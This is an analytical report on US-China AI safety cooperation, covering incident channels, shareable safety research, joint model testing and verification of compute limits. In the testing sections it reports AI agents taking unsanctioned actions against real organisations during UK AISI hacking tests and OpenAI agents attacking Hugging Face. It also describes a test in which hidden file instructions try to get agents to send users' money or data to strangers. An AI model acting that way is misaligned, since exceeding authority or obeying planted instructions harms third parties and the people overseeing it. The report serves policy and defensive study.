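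Part of the reason is that Chinese officers have long objected to American patrols near their coast and suspect that safety rules make the patrols less risky and therefore more frequent. This objection applies less to AI, because neither country would be asserting a right if one of its AI agents accidentally crashed a hospital's computers, and Chinese agents could just as easily end up in American networks. But the AI channel is part of the trade negotiations, and either government could suspend it in the next trade dispute. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which might give the channel a second base outside the trade negotiations.

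### Supporters and sceptics

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two countries can set up an alert system without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that they are vulnerable to the same things. Sun thinks named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. But George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, said the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust.

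The history mostly supports Sun. The superpowers trusted each other very little when they opened the hotline in 1963, and not much more in 1972. But they had just been through a crisis that frightened them both, and AI has not yet caused one between the United States and China.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the alert system is easily achievable but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively. He also points out that it leaves out the companies. This is a serious gap, because the companies will usually know about a problem first and may face lawsuits or lose customers if they report it.

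Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any cooperation. He still expects the talks to help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term aim was to discuss how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

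The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would prevent some incidents instead of reporting them, but both governments would have to regulate their companies in similar ways. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first while Washington was slow, although a state cannot speak for the American government in a crisis.

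At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gong Ke proposed a more modest next step, saying the two sides should put the incident mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

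## Which kinds of AI safety research rivals can share

An incident channel would let one country warn another that an AI system had gone wrong, but it would not help either country make such failures less common. For that, they would have to share AI safety research, the technical work of finding, measuring and reducing the harm AI systems may cause. Much of this research is harmless to share, but some could help a rival build more capable AI or reveal what a government knows about weapons.

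In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues tried to identify the AI safety research that rivals can share. They named four risks of cooperating and used them to compare four areas of safety research.

### The four risks

Joint work on safety may make AI more capable everywhere, which is a loss for a state that wants a new capability to itself or thinks nobody should have it yet. Joint work may also help the rival in particular, which worries the leading state most because it has more to teach. Only this second risk concerns relative gains, since a general advance could leave the gap between two countries unchanged and still put both in more danger.

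Cooperation may also expose secrets that aren't about AI. For example, researchers may need to know a great deal about a country's networks to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to them. Finally, a hostile partner may use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides write together.

### Safety work that makes AI stronger

The best-known example of the first two risks is training with human feedback. After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

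P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

The formula isn't specific to safety. A model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions if people prefer refusals, and it learns to write better code if they prefer code that works. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. RAND adds that the same method could teach a model Communist Party ideology. Sharing the basic method would help a rival little now, since Chinese researchers have published their own versions, but sharing a new method with similar effects would help more.

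Techniques for testing a model can also improve it. Evaluators who want to know how much harm a model could do have to get its best performance out of it, which they call elicitation. Researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found in 2022 that one early technique, telling a model to think step by step, raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. Testers who left out this instruction would have badly underestimated the model, but anyone could also use it to get better results in ordinary work. Bucknall and colleagues note that some models now come with the instruction built in.

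Test questions about biological weapons can reveal what a state's specialists know, and a developer who wants a model with that dangerous ability could use the scores as a target. RAND points out that a developer could train a model on the tasks in a hacking test.

Safety research sometimes improves capabilities later and by accident. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, mainly to find out whether it is safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese companies, which have trouble getting enough chips.

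### How the four areas compare

Verification methods are ways to check a claim about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures, including standards for reporting incidents and the frameworks in which companies say what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. The fourth area is evaluations of AI models. The table gives the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues and summarizes the reason for each.

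| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Lets a hostile partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal: it checks a claim about a model and does not improve the model | Minimal: the two sides can check only properties they both already know about | Minimal to moderate: designing a check on chips may require details of the chips | Minimal to moderate: a partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance |
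| **Protocols** | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the two sides can choose subjects they both understand | Minimal: most of the knowledge is public, and the two sides can avoid sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody touches an AI system, though states sometimes bend standards in their own favour |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help people build stronger models | Minimal to moderate: the rival can use the tools too, but its partners may notice | Moderate: a shared facility may build on national ones with secret details | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor |
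| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate: elicitation techniques add a little to what developers already do | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: tests of weapons knowledge or hacking contain specialist secrets | Minimal to moderate: sharing questions does little harm, but giving access to a model is riskier |

Verification and protocols appear easier to cooperate on because the two sides can mostly work with what they already know. A verifier only has to check a developer's claim about what data it used to train a model, while an evaluator might try to discover what the data were, which is more likely to reveal something new. Each side is also more likely to trust a verification method it helped to develop. The partners could guard against backdoors by publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

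These ratings are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. The paper does not define how much harm counts as moderate, and its 22 authors all worked at Western institutions, so they may have missed some of the Chinese government's concerns. The ranking could also easily change, because verification is only one step below evaluations in three of the columns and level with them in the fourth. No rating is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations altogether.

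The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation. Suppose a shared definition of an AI incident would cause a state 0.5 units of harm and prevent 1, while a joint test would cause 4 and prevent 10. The definition is much less risky, but the test's net benefit is twelve times as large. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, does try to weigh benefits. It scores national policies and raises the value of not racing from 3 to 5 after accounting for deterrence and cooperation. But these scores only illustrate an argument, and they do not distinguish between kinds of safety research.

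### An easier project: defining a serious incident

The incident channel will need a common definition of a serious AI incident. Suppose the two sides' first draft defines one as an AI system entering computers in the other country without permission and without anyone having ordered it to.

Writing such a sentence doesn't teach either side how to build better AI. It also need not expose many secrets, because the exception for intrusions ordered by a government lets both sides keep quiet about their spying. But a delegation that fought hard to exclude one kind of failure might reveal that its companies had experienced it.

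A hostile partner could try to shape a shared definition in its own favour, though it could not hide a backdoor in one. Bucknall and colleagues describe how China has done this with technical standards. Under world trade rules, countries should prefer international standards to their own. Chinese companies and officials have pushed standards that suit them through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and China can then impose those standards on foreign companies in its market. Bucknall and colleagues regard such behaviour as the exception. Each government might want a definition of an AI incident that covers the other's typical failures better than its own.

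The draft would not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because both companies are American, but it would cover a similar attack on a Chinese company. It would also exclude a riot started by a chatbot spreading a rumour, and Beijing might object to that exclusion. Chan explains in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese policymakers worry most about political and social risks, such as fake videos of leaders or young people becoming dependent on chatbots. American AI companies worry more about losing control of systems that improve themselves. Both countries fear cyberattacks and runaway systems, so an agreed definition would probably have to start with those risks.

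Bucknall and colleagues' framework rates how dangerous cooperation would be, not how hard it would be to agree, so it does not capture this difficulty. The United States might also learn more from China than it taught. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it.

### A harder project: testing hacking ability together

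Suppose the two governments want to test together how well the best American and Chinese models can hack. If they use published tasks, the models may have seen the answers during training, which would inflate their scores. New tasks avoid this, but the specialists who write them draw on software flaws and methods of attack that the other side may not know. The testers then have to choose prompts and tools that bring out the models' full ability, so each side sees the other's techniques for doing this.

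Supplying the models is harder still. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards to test for national security risks. An American company would be very unlikely to give such a model to a Chinese institute. CAISI can also run its tests in classified settings, and according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the government has begun to build a classified process for evaluating cyber risks under an executive order of June 2026. American officials might therefore not even be free to discuss their results.

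*Position* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if both the model's owner and the tester can keep their secrets, and that current methods protect testers especially poorly. One possible remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the model could answer the tester's questions without either side seeing the other's material. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of this idea, but nobody has shown that it would satisfy two rival governments.

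Running the test is dangerous even if both partners are honest. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests agents' hacking abilities, it gives them open internet access and turns off some safety filters, as its *Incident Report* explains. In July 2026, it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two.

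If each run of a joint test independently carried the same risk, ten runs would have a 57% chance of producing at least one such action. If an American agent entered a Chinese company's network during the test, Beijing might not believe it was an accident. Bucknall and colleagues considered only what a hostile partner might do, so their fourth rating for evaluations now looks too low for tests of hacking. Better precautions can reduce this risk. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

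### What national institutes have tested together

Friendly governments already run joint AI tests. Since 2024, AI institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States have belonged to an international network, which China has not joined. The network's members completed a pilot test in November 2024. Their second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. All the members except the United States took part in the third and largest exercise, on AI agents.

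*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks of private information. In some tasks, a user asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agents' tools only simulated payments and messages, so a failure could not hurt anyone.

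The institutes tested agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. In the best-performing combinations of model and risk, the agents behaved safely 60–70% of the time. The figure was about 99% in an earlier exercise based on ordinary conversations, although the models and subjects also differed. The institutes also had two other models judge the results, and these disagreed with human judges on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

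In the part on hacking, Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two open models on published tasks and varied the settings. One model became less accurate when the testers let its answers vary more, while the other hardly changed. Doubling how much text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that faults in the test computers had affected 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed. Rival governments that got different scores for the same model might suspect each other of cheating when the cause was a setting or a bug.

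The exercise exposed almost no secrets, since it relied mostly on public tasks and withheld the models' names. Rivals could copy this design with little risk. But they would learn less about the most dangerous systems, because public tasks and open models leave out much of what governments want to know. Closer allies have gone further. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published the results in December 2024.

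Even friendly institutes hold some information back from each other, so rivals will need stricter rules for sharing than allies do. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Canada's institute recommends publishing an evaluation's methods and uncertainties but not details that could enable misuse or spoil the test (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's industry ministry).

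Some of the shared work reaches China anyway. In July 2026, the network published its first guide to good practice, which includes advice on elicitation (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Shanghai AI Lab has used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, to evaluate Chinese and foreign models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. This did not require Britain to give the laboratory access to computers or reveal Britain's own test questions. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that software like Inspect probably carries little risk of exposing secrets, so their moderate ratings for infrastructure apply better to shared computers.

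### Later views of the ratings

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopted the idea that rivals share some interests in safety research. It compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further, stating that sharing much of what researchers learn often puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. Its priorities include work that Bucknall and colleagues would treat as sensitive, such as tougher hacking tests and studies of how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon.

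More than 100 people contributed to the 2026 document, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. This shows that the idea appeals to people on both sides, but it is not an independent check on the ratings, because Bucknall and several others who wrote the 2025 paper also contributed. People can also agree that a hacking test is important without committing to build it with a rival.

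The same document suggests that the subject of the research may matter more than the area. For example, rivals could share filters for keeping child abuse images out of training data with almost no risk. Researchers already know fairly well how to do this, and the main task is to get developers to adopt common filters. A filter for weapons knowledge would be more sensitive, because it would show what a government's specialists wanted to remove.

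Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues. He thinks sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities could be one of the most valuable results of talks between the two countries, and calls such discussions "delicate but doable". If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

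One way to make Sheehan's rule more precise is to let H be the harm a state expects from accidents with its rival's AI, and c the harm it suffers each time that AI becomes 1% more capable. If 25% safer means a quarter less expected harm, sharing is worthwhile when

0.25 × H > 2 × c, or H > 8 × c

The state should therefore share the technique if it would accept a rival that is 8% more capable in exchange for ending all such accidents. Sheehan does not explain how to measure either percentage, and the two sides would have to estimate both before knowing how the rival would use the technique. If a direct exchange seems too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing.

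In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour a similar exchange of good practice on cyber threats, weapons and unreliable AI. They would keep access to American models off the agenda, which would remove one of the greatest risks of a joint test. A report by some Chinese experts, summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, goes further and proposes shared evaluation tools and testing platforms as part of a system for warning other countries about dangers.

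### The case against sharing

RAND makes the strongest objection to sharing safety research itself. If a safety method made China's AI more reliable, China might use that AI in more weapons and other critical systems, becoming a stronger competitor while still running serious risks. The objection resembles the worry that better locks on nuclear weapons would lead a country to deploy more of them.

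RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques themselves, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to withhold techniques that greatly improve a model. But withholding techniques that mainly make a model safer also leaves Chinese models without that protection in the meantime. This puts some Americans at risk too, since American companies increasingly use Chinese open models, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

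Other critics object mainly to limits on AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", so America should not slow down in the hope that China would do the same. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, argued that Beijing wins whenever the United States makes itself slower and more afraid to experiment, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. A common definition or testing method would not require either country to slow down.

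*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the Washington think tank R Street, supports talks but opposes any binding agreement. It notes that the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, and that Japan left the naval treaties in 1934 after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. Both examples show the risk of accepting limits that the other side may break or abandon. Sharing research carries less of this risk, because a country that adopts a good test can keep using it even if its partner withdraws.

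Sheehan does not think the two sides need to trust each other. American officials cannot take their Chinese counterparts' word that they are testing for a danger, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the Chinese officials have thought seriously about the problem. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, likewise argues from Beijing that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

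Distrust is a much stronger objection to cooperation when a country has to rely on results its rival reports. American researchers can try a Chinese testing method on their own models and see whether it works. But if a Chinese company announces that its newest model passed the test, they cannot confirm this without some way to check which model the company tested and how.

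## What a joint verification experiment for AI would have to show

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, an engineering firm that makes verification equipment, names the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for building ways to check a rival's AI. When the American and Soviet governments ran that experiment in 1988, they had already agreed to measure an explosion's yield and to limit it to 150 kilotons. They had two competing methods to compare, each could visit the other's test site, and they needed the results for a treaty they had signed. For AI, some of these conditions have only partial substitutes and others have none.

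### What the two sides would measure

The most likely quantity to verify is training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and an outsider can relate it to chips, electricity and time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training compute and check the cap by tracking AI chips. No government has agreed to such a cap. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it only places extra duties on developers who cross it.

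In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different quantity. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its log-perplexity shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. The post proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain value until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

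Perplexity is a better measure of a model's abilities than compute, but rivals would find it hard to compare. The score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens, and it doesn't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's own test. But Microsoft had special access to the test and divides text the same way OpenAI does. A developer with advance access to the test text could also train on it. The score applies only to the model a developer presents, so inspectors would still have to examine the developer's chips to rule out a better one.

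Choosing the limit would be political, as it was in 1974. The 150-kiloton limit suited the American weapons programme. Van der Vink and Paine note that it also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large explosions in Nevada damaged Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on an Arctic island. An AI limit would also affect the two sides unequally. The Washington think tank IFP estimated in 2026 that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so a cap near the size of the largest American runs would at first restrict only American companies.

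Equal access would be difficult too. The White House has said that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, so American inspectors might need Thailand's permission to check a Chinese training run. In 1988, each side also brought its own instruments, whereas a check built into Nvidia's chips would require China to trust American hardware.

There is also no treaty that would use the result. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the new US-China dialogue has no way to verify anything. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the dialogue to become anything like an arms control deal. Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be hard to achieve in the near term.

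### How the proposed checks would work

Most of the proposals build on a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched it. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret stock.

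Sampling works well for detecting large training runs. If a country has 200,000 chips and a secret run uses 20,000 of them, a randomly chosen chip has a 10% chance of having been used in the run. Inspectors who examine 29 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared computing is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared large-scale computing. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use equipment attached from outside, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

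**Counting chips and data centres** is the basis for all other verification. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few factories make nearly all of those chips. Governments could therefore track most new chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises tracking chips rather than data centres, which makes sense because owners can move chips between buildings. The count would miss smuggled chips and might miss some that China makes itself.

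**Records made by the chips** would reveal the most about how a developer uses them. Nvidia already sells chips that can securely report some facts about the code they are running. But researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor by slightly changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits for an inspector to find. Baker and colleagues think existing chips may need replacing if they are not secure enough.

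**Re-running samples** avoids this problem, because each side can use its own computers. *If you can't trust then verify* explains a draft design by the researcher Naci Cankaya for checking inference, the use of a trained model to answer questions:

1. A glass splitter copies the light signal that carries each answer out of the data centre. The inspectors' computer turns the copy into a hash, a short code that identifies the answer without revealing it, and only the hash leaves the building.
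2. The inspectors choose some answers to check. They can do so at random.
3. For each one, the host sends the original question and the model weights to a sealed room. Computers belonging to both sides run the calculation again and see whether the result has the same hash.
4. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

The sealed room serves the same purpose as the information barrier for plutonium, and the sampling uses the same arithmetic. If n random checks find no violations, the inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 3/n of the answers break the rules, or less than 1% if n is 300.

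Whether 1% is low enough depends on the rule being verified. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, 1% is 200 chips, which would take about 40 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But 1% of a busy model's answers could include a lot of help with a biological weapon.

Training is harder to re-run than inference. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results during training, so checking one moment of it could mean taking over the whole data centre and starting again from the last saved version of the model. Rounding differences can also make the re-run's results differ slightly from the original, even if the developer reported the original run honestly.

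**Network taps** copy the data that chips send one another, so inspectors can check whether the traffic matches the declared work. The traffic is highly sensitive, so a trusted computer would have to analyse it on site.

**Power meters** reveal much less. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, so a data centre's power use has large, coordinated peaks, while inference usually draws less power, and more evenly. IFP reports early evidence that the two may be easy to tell apart if nobody is trying to hide anything. A cheat could make training look like inference, but this would probably slow the training, and nobody yet knows how well it would work.

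**On-site inspection** would let people count chips, check seals and look for cables that bypass the taps. Governments have accepted such inspections before. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they could X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. IFP also describes AI inspectors, in which a trusted model would read a company's secret files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The company might try to manipulate the model with text hidden in the files.

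**Whistleblowers** need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 100 people has an 87% chance of coming out that year, but one shared by 10 people has only an 18% chance. This assumes they decide independently, which is unlikely in a country that punishes informers severely.

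| Method | What it could prove | What it could reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | How much computing a country can do | Locations and capacity | Partly available; smuggling leaves gaps |
| Records made by chips | Which code and model ran | Potentially almost everything, if insecure | Basic features on sale; not secure enough against a state |
| Re-running samples | That declared work is real | Little outside the sealed room | Pilot for inference under way; training harder |
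| Network taps | That chips did only the declared work | Sensitive data, unless analysed on site | Part of the same pilot |
| Power meters | Roughly what kind of work ran | Timing and scale of work | Meters exist; untested against determined cheats |
| On-site inspection | That chips and seals are where they should be | Building layout and equipment | Long used in arms control, not for AI treaties |
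| Whistleblowers and interviews | That a violation occurred, if someone talks | Whatever the person knows | Could start soon; effectiveness unknown |

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but they warned that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. A year later, IFP similarly called the field's technology immature and reported that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. The main reports also share authors. Miles Brundage, for example, helped write both Baker and colleagues' paper and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Agreement among these reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

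### A limit of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations. A developer has 20,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The largest legal run takes

10^26 / (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

Inspectors can count the chips and the days, but the chips' speed is harder to measure because it depends on how efficiently the developer's software uses them. Suppose the true speed could be up to 25% higher or lower than the inspectors' estimate. When they calculate a total of 10^26 operations, the developer may have carried out anywhere from 0.75 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^26.

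The error could also lead to a false accusation. A developer with slow software would need 193 days to carry out the 10^26 operations the treaty allows, and the inspectors would count 1.33 × 10^26. If the treaty tolerated counts that high, a developer with fast software could carry out 1.67 × 10^26 operations in the same 193 days, two-thirds more than the limit. To be certain that nobody exceeded the limit, the two governments would have to stop every run when the count reached 0.8 × 10^26, after 116 days.

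How much a measurement error matters depends on what a cheat would gain from it. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted an uncertainty factor of two for nuclear tests. They reasoned that one oversized test would bring little military advantage and that a long series of them would be noticed. By that standard, a 25% error is tolerable. IFP says training efficiency may be growing at least tenfold a year. At that rate, an extra 25% of compute is worth about five weeks of ordinary progress, and an extra 67% is worth less than twelve weeks.

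Splitting the run across sites is a more serious problem. If the developer puts 5,000 chips at each of four sites, each site carries out only 0.25 × 10^26 operations in 145 days. No site would violate a rule that applied to each site separately. The sites would have to exchange results over slow long-distance links, but newer training methods let groups of computers work for long periods between exchanges. Even if the delays cut the speed by 20%, the run would take only 181 days.

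The treaty would therefore have to limit the total compute for each model. Inspectors at every site would have to check whether that site was exchanging weights or updates with others. They would also have to count the compute that went into any earlier model the developer started from. Otherwise the developer could stop at the limit, rename the model and continue training it.

None of this helps if one of the sites is secret. A secret site with 1,000 chips would do little harm at this limit, since it would take almost eight years to complete the run. A site with all 20,000 chips would draw roughly 30 megawatts, including cooling, and intelligence agencies would have some chance of noticing that.

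### Better algorithms

Critics object that a compute limit becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with each operation. OpenAI's figures have made this worry more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the log-perplexity scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70, where OpenAI expects new transformative abilities, would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

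These figures do not show how quickly a compute limit would lose its effect, because the score improves with more compute as well as with better algorithms. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI also attributes most of the jump to long-term research and investment in compute. A compute limit would have prevented whatever part of the jump came from larger training runs.

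METR's separate study of Anthropic supports the critics more directly. Stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reports that Anthropic's models have improved on tests 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that METR is convinced faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two. The treaty could lower its limit at the same pace, but checking compliance would become much harder. After two years, 200 chips could complete the banned run in 145 days. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months. In a country with 200,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 of them, instead of the 29 they would need now, for the same chance of finding one that had taken part.

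A compute limit could therefore give governments a year or two, but probably not a decade. They could use that time to agree on a measure closer to what they fear, such as perplexity or tests of dangerous abilities. They could also extend the limit to the experiments that lead to better algorithms, since these use many chips too, but that would mean monitoring far more of each company's work.

### Private owners, copied weights and mixed uses

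Governments controlled the nuclear test sites, but companies own most of the data centres that train advanced AI. Laws can remove this obstacle, and inspectors already visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither the United States nor China has such a law for AI. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese laboratory during training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed such a right in the United States, but it is not law there either. Admitting foreign inspectors would be a much bigger step.

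AI companies may resist inspections less than Pfizer did when Russian inspectors came. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking Washington to support tools for pacing AI development, and several company heads have since backed the idea. The companies may still object to opening their data centres to inspectors, which is harder than signing a letter.

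Trained model weights are a harder problem. A state that steals or downloads them gets the result of a training run without using the compute, so inspectors can't detect this by counting chips. IFP says well-resourced states can currently steal American companies' weights and the companies cannot prevent it. Verification can still limit how a state uses the weights, since it needs many chips to run a powerful model for millions of users or to train a stronger one from it. But running a few copies may be enough for hacking or weapons research. A compute treaty would also need good security at the companies, and it could do nothing about models whose weights are already public.

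Inspectors may also be unable to tell what a computation is for. The same chips train models and run them, and developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt tasks, which looks much like ordinary use from outside. Vaynman and Volpe would expect this to make control very difficult. Inspectors wouldn't need to know a computation's purpose to check a limit on the total number of operations, but they would for more ambitious rules. IFP gives the example of a rule that allows a certain kind of training only if it makes models safer, and says this may be impossible to verify even in principle.

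Baker and colleagues add that verifying compliance with a rule does not make the rule a good one. Inspectors could prove that every model stayed below 10^26 operations, and one of those models could still be dangerous.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of the comparison stress that a leading AI model needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which, like the explosive material for a nuclear bomb, come from a few expensive plants. The superpowers also verified nuclear agreements without trusting each other, so distrust between Washington and Beijing need not prevent verification.

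But the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not fall tenfold a year, and nobody can copy a bomb as a file. A nuclear test also shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run leaves no comparable trace. States are also reluctant to accept limits because AI has many uses and they know little about its future military value, according to War on the Rocks. It recommends starting with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals less likely to misread each other.

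The comparison is most useful as a guide to method, because it shows that two hostile governments can test measuring equipment together and write detailed rules for its use. It gives much less reason to expect that a single number will remain a good measure of the danger from AI for 16 years, as explosive yield did for nuclear tests between the signing and ratification of the test limit.

### The trials so far

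No American–Chinese trial of AI verification had been made public by early December 2026. The existing pilots are small and Western. Amodo is building a system that taps the network and re-runs samples on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with older H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes.

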